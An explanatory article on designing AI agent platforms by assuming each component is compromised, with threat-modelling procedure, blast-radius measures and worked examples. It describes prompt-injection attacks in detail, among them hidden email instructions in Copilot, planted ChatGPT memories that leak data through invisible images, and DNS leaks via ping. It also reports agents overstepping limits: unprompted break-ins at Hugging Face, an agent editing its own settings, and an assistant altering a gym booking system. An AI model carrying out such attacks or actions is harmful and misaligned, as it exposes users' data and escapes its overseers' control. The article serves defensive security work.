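# Security by architecture for AI platforms: threat modelling from an assumed compromise

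## AI platforms and the assumption of compromise

Security by architecture means designing an AI platform so that damage stays within known limits when a part misbehaves or an attacker takes it over. Designers assume that each part in turn has already failed and work out what that failure would expose. The phrase describes a practice, not a standard. Most of the ideas come from some fifty years of work on operating systems, networks and web browsers.

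An AI platform is a product built around an AI model. For example, a company might give its staff an assistant that reads their mail and documents and can send messages for them. The assistant uses a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. Software around it, called the harness, gives it the company's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. Tools are operations, such as "search mail" or "send message", that the model can request by writing in a fixed format. The harness runs the requested operation, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools in this way is an agent.

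The other parts connect to this loop. Connectors link the agent to outside services, here the mail server and the document store. Many platforms also have a memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next, and an execution environment, where the agent can run code or save files. All of it runs on the company's own servers or a provider's. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for every recent email about an event, a summary of what happened, and a text file containing the summary. That one-sentence request triggers a mail search, several retrievals and a write to local storage, and the user approves none of them individually.

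The retrieved mail enters the same input as the instructions, so the model may follow instructions hidden in a message. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 that exploits this. It is one of eleven cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere. The attacker sends the victim a message containing hidden instructions, and when the victim asks Copilot to summarise it, the model follows them. Copilot then searches for sensitive information, encodes it by "ASCII smuggling" (writing text in characters that the screen does not show) and puts it in a harmless-looking link. When the victim clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker.

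This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker did not have to steal a password or break into the mail server, because Copilot was designed to search the mailbox.

### What counts as a compromise

For design purposes, a component is compromised when it no longer acts as its owner intends, whatever the cause. Suppose the assistant is about to mail the payroll file to an address outside the company. The cause may be a hidden instruction, an employee who typed the wrong name, a model that misread a vague request, or a model that picked up a habit in training of finishing tasks by whatever route is open. Models have already shown this last kind of behaviour: in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an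 outside attacker.

These faults need quite different fixes, but they all produce the same request to send a given file to a given address. Such requests arise at what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the action boundary, the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources by opening files, running commands, using the network or changing stored state. A check at that boundary can stop an agent from sending payroll data outside the company without determining why it tried. The paper therefore applies the same requirements to outside manipulation, model error and misaligned objectives, and it does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system blocks it before it happens.

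The three causes are alike only in cases the rules cover. If the employee is allowed to send payroll files to the company's auditor and asks for the wrong month's file, the check lets it through. A summary with a false figure may not involve a protected resource. Unlike someone who makes a typing error, an attacker will look for gaps in the rules, so a designer who treats the causes alike has to design for the attacker.

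### Likelihood and damage

Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions reduces the likelihood, but relying on that alone is a problem because an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model-based guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. An attacker has a 63% chance of getting past such a guard in a hundred tries, and more than 99% in five hundred. Better training that cuts the failure rate to one in a thousand helps, but the attacker still has a 63% chance over a thousand tries. Assuming independence also understates the attacker's chances, since a competent attacker learns from the refusals.

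Security by architecture works on the other factor, the harm a compromise can cause, which engineers call its blast radius. The worst that a component can do once compromised must stay below a limit that the owner has accepted in advance, and something outside the component must enforce that limit. An assistant with no route for sending data outside the company cannot leak the mailbox to a stranger, even if a stranger's message has taken it over completely. It can still send colleagues unwanted messages or delete drafts, and small permitted harms can add up if they repeat. The limit does not measure how good the assistant is or make attacks rarer. Limiting harm complements work to make compromise less likely, and most of the argument in this field is about how far each can be relied on.

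### Where the assumption comes from

Designing for a hostile insider is older than the personal computer. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and commissioned a study of whether that could be safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the designers of existing systems "never considered other than a benign environment", so their controls caught little besides accidents. Anderson thought there was little chance of adding security afterwards. He was also unimpressed by "tiger teams", the attackers hired to test such systems. Every known team had succeeded, but he pointed out that if one had failed, the only safe conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

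The reference monitor, a concept that grew from this work, is the component that allows or refuses each action according to a policy. It must run on every security-relevant operation, resist tampering, and be simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. It belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of parts that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. On an AI platform the TCB would include the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs from each other, the policy and the monitor itself. Designers try to keep the TCB small because the system may not survive a fault there, though it should survive one anywhere else. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria discussed both concepts. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, the criteria came out in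 August 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set down eight design principles under the heading *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Two of them carry most of the load in what follows:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job needs. The two men's main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which is the cap on damage in its original form.
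- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. That includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify where each request comes from.

Their other principles explain why such checks often go wrong. Systems should list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block somebody, who complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets somebody in and may go unnoticed. Protection mechanisms should be small enough to inspect closely, because ordinary use does not reveal improper access paths. Any mechanism that several users share is a possible channel between them. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of the profession, but that simplicity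 and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Incomplete mediation undermines least privilege, because restricting permissions has no effect on anyone who can bypass the check.

Companies reached the same assumption in a different way, through defending their networks. For years they had defended the edge of the network and trusted whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, means no longer trusting something because it is inside the network. The US government's guide, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), assumes that an attacker is already present. It restricts each resource to those who need it and checks identity and authority on each request. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), a short piece promoting the AI developer's longer guide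 for companies, applies this approach to agents but adds that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. The Copilot case supports this, because an identity check would have found the right assistant acting for the right user.

### The browser precedent

The closest precedent is the web browser, which also has to process input from strangers. Early browsers ran as a single unit with all of the user's privileges, so one bug in the code that parsed pages could give an attacker control of the machine. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the alternative that Google Chrome adopted, a design that assumes an attacker has already broken in. In its threat model, the attacker has a domain with a valid certificate (about $5), a victim who visits it, and knowledge of an unpatched flaw that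 lets the attacker run any code inside the browser.

Chromium splits the browser into two parts. The rendering engine does the dangerous work of interpreting pages, scripts and images in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to the rest of the computer. The browser kernel holds the cookies, the saved passwords and the connections to the network and file system, which the engine must request from it. The engine also decodes site icons. The kernel fetches the icon file, passes it to the engine and receives a plain bitmap, which keeps flaws in the image decoder out of the kernel.

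Barth and colleagues reviewed a year of disclosed vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari to determine where in Chromium each would have occurred. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, Chromium's design would have mitigated 38, or about 70%. The count is counterfactual, the researchers worked at Google at the time, and they call counting vulnerabilities an imperfect measure, but it is one of the few numerical estimates of the benefit of this kind of design. Reis, Barth and Pizano write in *Browser Security* that the sandbox reduces the severity of vulnerabilities, which is only one of three factors in the risk to users.

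The design protected the user's files and kept out lasting malware, but it did not protect one website from another. An attacker who controlled the rendering engine could take the cookies for every site and read the stored passwords. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full privileges, because sandboxing them would have broken existing sites. Chromium's later *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* still assumes that attackers will take over renderers, and adds Site Isolation, which keeps different sites in separate processes. An assistant with access to a whole mailbox is in roughly the position of the 2008 engine, because isolating it from the operating system does not protect the mail it is allowed to read.

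### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers must treat the AI model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the surrounding system, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. Chromium's architecture treated the rendering engine the same way.

The term "untrusted" describes the model's place in the security argument, not its inherent behaviour. The researchers' position "neither assumes nor excludes" a model that is misaligned, games its objectives, or carries a backdoor in its parameters. A well-behaved model reduces the burden on the other defences, but the security guarantee must not depend on the model's good behaviour alone. Whether sufficiently robust models could make the other defences unnecessary is a separate dispute. The researchers also treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing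 base (TCB) itself, so any interface it can reach must withstand deliberate abuse, as an operating-system kernel must cope with any call that a hostile program makes.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also borrows from Saltzer and Schroeder but does not go this far. It assumes that the user's own agent and the user's direct requests are benign, and places the adversary in the outside tools and agents that the user's agent deals with. Its design limits what a hijacked agent can do by giving each task a temporary agent with only the data that task needs. But its threat model excludes an agent that goes wrong without outside prompting, which looks like a serious omission after the Hugging Face break-in.

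Treating the model as untrusted also departs from how people now build many agents. Christodorescu and colleagues, an overlapping group writing a few months earlier, observed that the model is often a central part of the TCB. In Copilot, for example, little besides the model's own judgement stopped a stranger's email from triggering a search of the mailbox. The group doubted that anyone could build provable defences on a probabilistic base. Moving the model out of the TCB avoids that difficulty but requires a policy that something more predictable can enforce.

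Writing that policy is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent has no fixed task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can ask for permissions when the user installs it. An agent gets its task from the user's instructions while it is running. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then the model's input may contain text from strangers, which makes it a poor basis for deciding what the agent may do next. Clearing the input first is safe, but it discards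 what the agent has learned.

The other change is that instructions and data share one input. As Zhang and colleagues recall, the standard design of digital computers also keeps programs and data in the same memory, and confusion between the two caused injection attacks on the web. Engineers responded by separating them. Processors can mark a region of memory so that nothing in it runs as code, and database programmers can send a command separately from the text a visitor typed. A language model, however, receives everything as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it works on. Developers have trained models to respect markers between instructions and data, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways past them.

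Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the problem, because people want agents to follow some of the instructions they find while working. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and if issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, a good assistant may decide to summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore has an authorised user, an administrator or the developer set the permissions policy, which outside content cannot widen by itself. The researchers leave open how to turn a one-line request into a policy that reflects what the user meant.

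## How to build a threat model from an assumed compromise

Writing a permissions policy for an agent requires knowing what the agent and the parts around it could do if they went wrong. A threat model is a written account of what in a system is worth protecting, how someone could harm it, and what would stop them. Many threat models start from a list of known attacks, but this kind starts by assuming that part of the system is already compromised.

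Most of this section uses the example of an imaginary shop, with illustrative numbers. The shop has an AI assistant that answers about 40 customer support cases a day. A language model reads each case and writes the reply. It keeps notes in a memory and reads them at the start of every case. A token, a string of characters that works like a key, lets it look up records in a database of 50,000 customers. A mail tool sends the replies, and a logging service records what the assistant did.

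### The procedure

1. List the components, the assets (whatever the owner wants to protect, such as customer records or money) and the credentials. Each credential gets its own entry, because a thief can use it without touching the component that normally holds it.
2. Draw an arrow for every route that text, data or requests can take between them. Mark the trust boundaries, where these pass between parts that the owner trusts differently.
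3. Suppose that one component is compromised, for whatever reason, and will do the worst that its position allows.
4. Trace what it can read, change and send, both directly and through other components that act on its requests.
5. On each path, find the first control that still works when this component is working against it.
6. Write down the harm that remains, including whatever each control lets through.
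7. Restore the component and start again with the next one.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests starting the list with tokens, the software and machines that run the agent, the gateways that allow or refuse its requests, and its tools.

An easy mistake when drawing the diagram is to put a boundary around the agent and trust its output as the company's own. AWS's *Design principles* for agents warn against this: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." If a stranger's email goes into the model, its summary may carry the stranger's instructions, and so may any note it saves.

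Tracing has to continue past the component that fails first, because a different one may do the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs show these as normal actions by a trusted agent. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them.

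A component can also do harm by failing to act. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, describes a hypothetical model that must stop a factory's production line when conditions threaten lives. If the model fails to do so, people may die, even though it hasn't read, changed or sent anything it shouldn't. Brauchler proposes a separate check for conditions known to be dangerous, which can halt production whatever the model concludes. So the trace should also cover what each component is supposed to do and what happens if it doesn't.

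The search for a control depends on what counts as independent. A reasonable test is that the compromised component cannot change the control, go round it, or supply the evidence on which it decides. Several common safeguards fail:

- If the model decides when to ask a person for approval, a compromised model can simply not ask. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* therefore puts the triggers for human review in the application's code.
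- If the model writes the description that the approver reads, it can describe the action falsely. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination.
- If the system reuses old permission decisions, they may no longer hold. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a support agent keeps relying on the permissions it got at start-up. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and goes on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.
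- If an agent can edit its own log, the log proves little about that agent. The same guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

Even good controls usually leave some harm to record in the threat model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both actions, and the agent can propose a change but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change that a reviewer has to catch.

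### Three measures of damage

OpenAI's guide defines three measures that make this record easier to compare across agents. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that the enforced controls don't prevent. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it has to make another decision.

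The guide applies these measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and draft messages to people outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. Suppose a person must approve each message. The agent can no longer send one by itself, but it has already read the records, and the approval doesn't cover other ways for data to leave. If the agent can also search the web, for example, it can put a customer's details in a search query, so its maximum completed effect is still disclosure. Without web search, the maximum completed effect shrinks to reading the records. The effective blast radius remains larger, because the approver may pass a reply that contains somebody else's details. The difference between those two measures is the harm that depends on the approver's judgement.

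The second example has no attacker. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. If the vendor and the amount are both within the rules, the payment goes through. But the renewal also commits the company to a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for new commitments.

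Measuring the maximum completed effect in dollars would have put it at the payment limit and missed the contract. The dollar figure could also have been wrong. If an agent may pay up to $1,000 without approval and the system doesn't count the payments, the agent can make a hundred of them and spend $100,000. The measure is only useful if "outcome" covers everything the agent can do in sequence before the next decision.

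The record should also show whether anyone can undo each effect. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had modified a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out the next day. The harm was small, but a spending limit would not have prevented it.

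### Reach as a graph

These measures are verbal, but a graph makes reach something that a program can compute. Each component, credential and store of data becomes a node, and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that control of *u* gives access to *v*. The reach of a component *x* is then

R(*x*) = { *v* : a path of arrows leads from *x* to *v* }.

A program finds this set by following every arrow out of *x*, then every arrow out of the nodes it has found, until it finds no new nodes. In the shop, arrows run from the customer's message to the model, from the model to the token, and from the token to the customer records. So anyone who can write to the support address can reach the records, even though no customer has a database account and a list of each person's permissions would not show this path.

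A control removes an arrow or narrows what can pass along it. To find what a compromised *x* can still reach, the program removes only the arrows that controls independent of *x* would block, and searches again. The possible harm within this smaller reachable set is the effective blast radius. If the search also stops wherever a new independent decision is needed, the worst outcome it finds is the maximum completed effect.

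The accuracy of the result depends on the arrows. If the graph shows read access to a database as control of it, the result will exaggerate the reach of the compromise. It helps to give each store two nodes, one for reading it and one for changing it.

A plain graph also treats a single path as enough to reach an asset, but some assets require two. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of encrypted personal data, which a thief can read only with both the stored file and the key. Such an asset can lie outside both R(*a*) and R(*b*) and still be exposed when both components are compromised. Without such assets, the pair would reach exactly R(*a*) ∪ R(*b*), and testing pairs would add nothing. Five components give 5 single compromises, 10 pairs and 31 combinations in all. It makes sense to test the single compromises first, then the pairs that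 a control relies on keeping apart.

### The support assistant, one component at a time

The shop is choosing between a broad token, which gives access to all 50,000 customer records, and a limited one, which gives access only to the record for the current case and expires when the case closes. With either token, the mail tool sends replies only to the address on the open case. The log keeps the full text of each case for 90 days.

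| Compromised component | What it can read, change or send | First independent control | What remains (illustrative numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the case, the memory and whatever the token opens; writes to memory; sends replies | The database checks the token; the mail tool checks the address | Broad token: 50,000 records. Limited token: 1 record per case. Harmful replies with either |
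| Memory | Puts text into the model's input in every later case | None before the model; after it, the same two checks | Broad token: 50,000 records. Limited token: 1 record per case until someone removes the text |
| Database token | Lets a thief read records from any machine that can reach the database | The database checks the token's scope and expiry | Broad token: 50,000 records. Limited token: 1 record until the case closes |
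| Mail tool | Reads every reply; sends anything to anyone | The company's mail server, if it restricts recipients | The text of 40 replies a day; false messages to permitted addresses |
| Logging service | Reads the logged cases; deletes or forges entries | For forgery, a second copy that the service cannot alter; for reading, none | Details of up to 3,600 customers |

The address check counts as a control when the model is compromised, but not when the mail tool is, because the mail tool performs the check.

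Suppose an attacker opens a case as an ordinary customer and hides an instruction in the message telling the model to look up other customers and put their details in its reply. The broad token exposes all 50,000 records. The address check doesn't help, because the attacker is the customer on the open case. With the limited token, the database releases only one record, the attacker's own.

That figure assumes the attack ends with the case, but the attacker can also tell the model to save a note, disguised as a house rule, to copy the customer's details into memory at the end of every case. Each new case then brings a valid token for one more record. If nobody notices for five days, the assistant handles 5 × 40 = 200 cases under the attacker's instruction. If each case concerns a different customer, the exposure grows from 1 record to 200. The attacker then sends a follow-up message on the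 original case, and the assistant replies with the collected details, without any token exceeding its scope or any email going to the wrong address.

To show this, the graph needs a separate model node for each case. An arrow leads from the first case's model node to the memory, and further arrows lead from the memory to the model node for every later case, which has its own arrow to that customer's record. If the system handles *r* cases a day and someone removes the note after *d* days, the exposure is *r* × *d* records, up to the size of the database. The limited token is still well worth having, because at 40 cases a day the attacker would need 1,250 days to collect all 50,000 records. Clearing the memory every night would cap the exposure at 40 records for each injection. A separate memory for each customer would bring it back to 1, and AWS recommends partitioning memory by user in this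 way.

Once the shop limits the token, a compromised logging service exposes data on more customers than the model could collect in five days. A review that looked only at the model would miss this. OpenAI advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content in these logs. Limiting the token also adds the service that issues it to the list of components. That service can open all 50,000 records, so it needs to go through the procedure too.

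### What other methods find and miss

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, has reviewers look for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applied to the shop, it should turn up the broad token and the log that its own service can forge. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that STRIDE can miss attacks made up of permitted steps. He describes a review of an office assistant in which the mailbox, the document search, the model and the tool permissions all pass. His example of an attack that such a review misses is EchoLeak, which exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot and, unlike Rehberger's attack, needed no click from the victim. The review would also miss the five-day attack on the shop.

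This is an objection to reviewing each part separately. Schneider himself thinks that STRIDE exposes the problem if the reviewer applies it to the whole attack path. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents, while OpenAI finds it easier to model the components separately and then combine the results. Both can be right if someone traces the paths between components.

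An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and works backwards through the steps that lead to it. OR joins steps where any one is enough, and AND joins steps where the attacker needs them all. To get other customers' details out of the shop, an attacker needs an instruction that reaches the model AND access to the records AND a way to send them out, so blocking any one of these defeats that plan. The plain graph cannot show that the attacker needs all three. Schneider builds trees for the riskiest paths, then asks what would happen if an attacker bypassed each control or adapted to it, or if someone had misconfigured it. A tree only covers goals that somebody has thought of, so one with "hijack the assistant" at its root would not lead to the 90 days of cases in the log.

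The method that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed at Intel starts from assets, such as a model, its training data or a store of documents. Analysts record whether an adversary could read each asset, change it, or only add to it. A separate catalogue lists the capabilities that each known attack requires. In one example, an attacker wants to get offensive pictures past an image filter that screens advertisements. The attacker must be able to add pictures with a hidden pattern to the filter's training data and to submit advertisements that carry the pattern. The attack is in scope if the system allows both, since it fails with only one.

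The main benefit is that analysts study the product once and compare each new attack with what they recorded, whereas with a catalogue of attack techniques such as MITRE's ATLAS they have to go back over the product for every attack. They also have to write down what they assume about parts they cannot inspect, such as a supplier's model, and why. This is better than leaving the entry blank, although one accepted justification, the supplier's reputation, is weak evidence. The method can only find attacks that are already in the catalogue. The case study covered a system that answers questions from company documents, so it doesn't show how well the method handles an agent that sends mail or pays bills.

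Brauchler's 2024 paper is the closest forerunner of this procedure. It treated the model as a "threat actor" because known attacks could reach every asset that the model could. Designers should therefore deny the model anything they would not give an attacker. This rule excludes the broad token. Applied strictly, it would also rule out any assistant that reads its owner's mail, since nobody would give an attacker access to their mailbox. Brauchler recognised that the ideal design, a model that takes in data from users and only returns a response, was too limited to last. He also analysed only the new risks that models introduce, so his paper is less useful for dealing with a dishonest logging service.

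### What official guidance asks for

The US government is still developing its guidance on AI agents. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes harm from misaligned models among the security risks, even when nobody has attacked the models, and lists least privilege and zero trust among the defences. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

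The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in the responses, including guidance written specifically for agents, a policy layer that enforces fixed rules, narrowly limited credentials, and monitoring that can roll actions back. NIST has also proposed single-agent and multi-agent versions of its general catalogue of security controls. Lists of controls like these are useful once a company knows which attack paths it has to block.

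OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a list of ten risks for agents, which Schneider sets out:

- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that cascade
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
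- rogue agents

The five-day attack on the shop combines a hijacked goal, a misused tool and poisoned memory, all of which are on OWASP's list of ten risks. The list is a good check for paths that the trace has missed, but it names and ranks risks without showing how they combine in a particular system. OWASP has also matched the risks to the requirements of an audit standard for agents, but cautions that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

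The guidance that CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies released on 1 May is more direct about threat modelling. The agencies advise organisations to make a threat model when they plan to deploy an agent, using up-to-date lists of risks such as OWASP's and ATLAS. They also recommend testing the response to a compromised agent and having outsiders regularly review designs that carry high privileges, but they do not set out steps for tracing a compromise. To analyse a whole system, they recommend STPA-Sec, a security version of a method from safety engineering. Analysts using it start from losses that the owner cannot accept and identify which commands, given or withheld, could cause them, so it would cover the factory model that stays silent. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out the shop's assistant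 because it reads customer records.

### Setting priorities

A team with two weeks to spend can decide what to fix first by comparing the harm that remains when each component fails on its own. This harm differs a great deal between components, even though everything can look urgent when designers suppose that every component is compromised. The shop should deal with the broad token first, because it puts 50,000 records within the model's reach. Once the token is limited, the exposure of the 3,600 customers in the log becomes more pressing. OpenAI recommends ranking whole deployments in a similar way, by what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard those actions are to reverse.

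Ranking by harm alone always puts the trusted computing base first. The service that issues the shop's tokens would head the list, although no customer's message ever reaches it. The ranking therefore has to include likelihood too, and the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance ranks agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility together. Some comparisons need no probabilities. If one component reaches at least as much as another, and strangers can influence it more easily, it should come first. The model with the broad token therefore ranks above the log, since it exposes more customers and reads strangers' messages all day.

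This rule doesn't settle every case. Once the shop limits the token, the model is still the easier target, but the issuing service can expose far more. The threat model can show that 50,000 records depend on that service and 200 on the shared memory. To choose between them, the shop has to estimate how likely each compromise is, and the agencies' guidance gives no method for this. The choice also depends on how much worse the assistant would be without its memory.

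## How architectural security differs from feature-level security

The shop could have taken the more familiar approach of testing the model, the memory and the mail tool separately and fixing whatever problems each test found. This is feature-level security, which protects each feature with its own checks, such as filters, reviews and permission prompts. A reviewer working this way examines whether a feature resists attack, while a designer working on the architecture considers what happens if it doesn't.

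A reviewer looking at the shop's memory would add a filter for suspicious notes and measure how many it catches. A designer would find that one note reaches every later case, and so would give each customer a separate memory. Both measures are worth having, but the filter's catch rate, however high, doesn't show how many customers a missed note would expose.

### Three features that each pass review

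Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads mail, remembers things between conversations and shows pictures in its replies. Reviewers check each feature separately and correctly conclude that the mail reader opens only the signed-in user's mailbox, that nobody can see another user's saved notes, and that a malformed picture can't take over the app. The image renderer fetches a picture from whatever web address appears in a reply, much as a browser does.

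An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model follows the instruction and saves a note. The note contains instructions to end every reply with a picture (which can be invisible) from the attacker's server and to add the user's latest message to the picture's address. From then on, the renderer requests that address whenever the assistant replies, and the attacker's server logs the user's message.

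Each review depended on an assumption about someone else's feature. The mail reviewers assumed that reading a message is harmless, which is true of a program that only displays messages. The memory reviewers assumed that notes come from the user, and the renderer reviewers assumed that replies serve the user.

A designer only has to suppose that the text of a reply is hostile and ask where the renderer could then send data, rather than foresee this particular chain. The renderer could send it anywhere on the internet, whether the text came from an email, a web page or the model's own mistake.

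### SpAIware

In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who also found the Copilot attack, built almost exactly this attack against ChatGPT's macOS app, using a web page or document instead of the email. He named it SpAIware and described it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

OpenAI had received reports of both weaknesses before Rehberger combined them in one attack. In April 2023 it received a report that pictures could carry data out of ChatGPT, and that December it added a check on whether a web address was safe to display. But the check ran in the user's app, and only the web version had it, so the iPhone app stayed vulnerable and the new macOS and Android apps shipped with the same flaw. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed that report as a matter of model safety, not security, which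 is defensible if the worst a false memory can do is mislead the user. A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send out every later message and reply through invisible pictures.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the leak to violations of three principles. Outside content could change a store that ChatGPT presumably trusted as a record of the user's preferences, so part of the trusted computing base (TCB) was open to tampering. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it, which violated least privilege. Private conversations reached an untrusted server, which violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data must not reach places the policy hasn't cleared, even when each step is allowed. Complete mediation arguably failed too, because each app had to run a check itself, and a new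 app could leave it out.

OpenAI's fix in September 2024 closed the route that let data out through pictures, but websites could still write to the memory, as Embrace The Red pointed out at the time. If OpenAI was going to close only one of the two routes, it probably chose the right one, since other attacks also used pictures to get data out. But assistants keep gaining access to new data and new ways to send it out. In *ZombieAgent*, researchers at the security firm Radware again planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, this time through a shared file, and again got data out, partly through pictures. By then, ChatGPT also had connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, so there was more to steal, as eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains.

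### Eleven attacks and five principles

SpAIware is one of the eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts by the principles they violated. The five principles are least privilege, complete mediation, TCB tamper resistance, secure information flow and "human weak link", which requires a design to account for mistakes people make when approving, configuring or programming things. The researchers found that every attack violated secure information flow, so the table below lists only the other principles.

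| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden instruction made Copilot put private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent published its own file system through a testing tool | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | A planted memory sent out later conversations | TCB tamper resistance (the text adds least privilege) |
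| Amp | The agent edited its own settings so that it could run any command | TCB tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led the agent to copy personal details from a logged-in site | Human weak link (the text omits it) |
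| Devin, secrets | The agent sent stored secrets to an attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket made a code editor leak credentials | Least privilege (the text adds complete mediation and TCB tamper resistance) |
| Claude Code | A code file made the agent leak keys through a network lookup | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

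In the paper's table, least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. The paper's written descriptions of the attacks give slightly different totals of seven, four, three and one, respectively.

The gap can be small, as it was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable. `ping` first looks up the machine's name, and an attacker who controls the records for that name can read any text the agent has put in the name.

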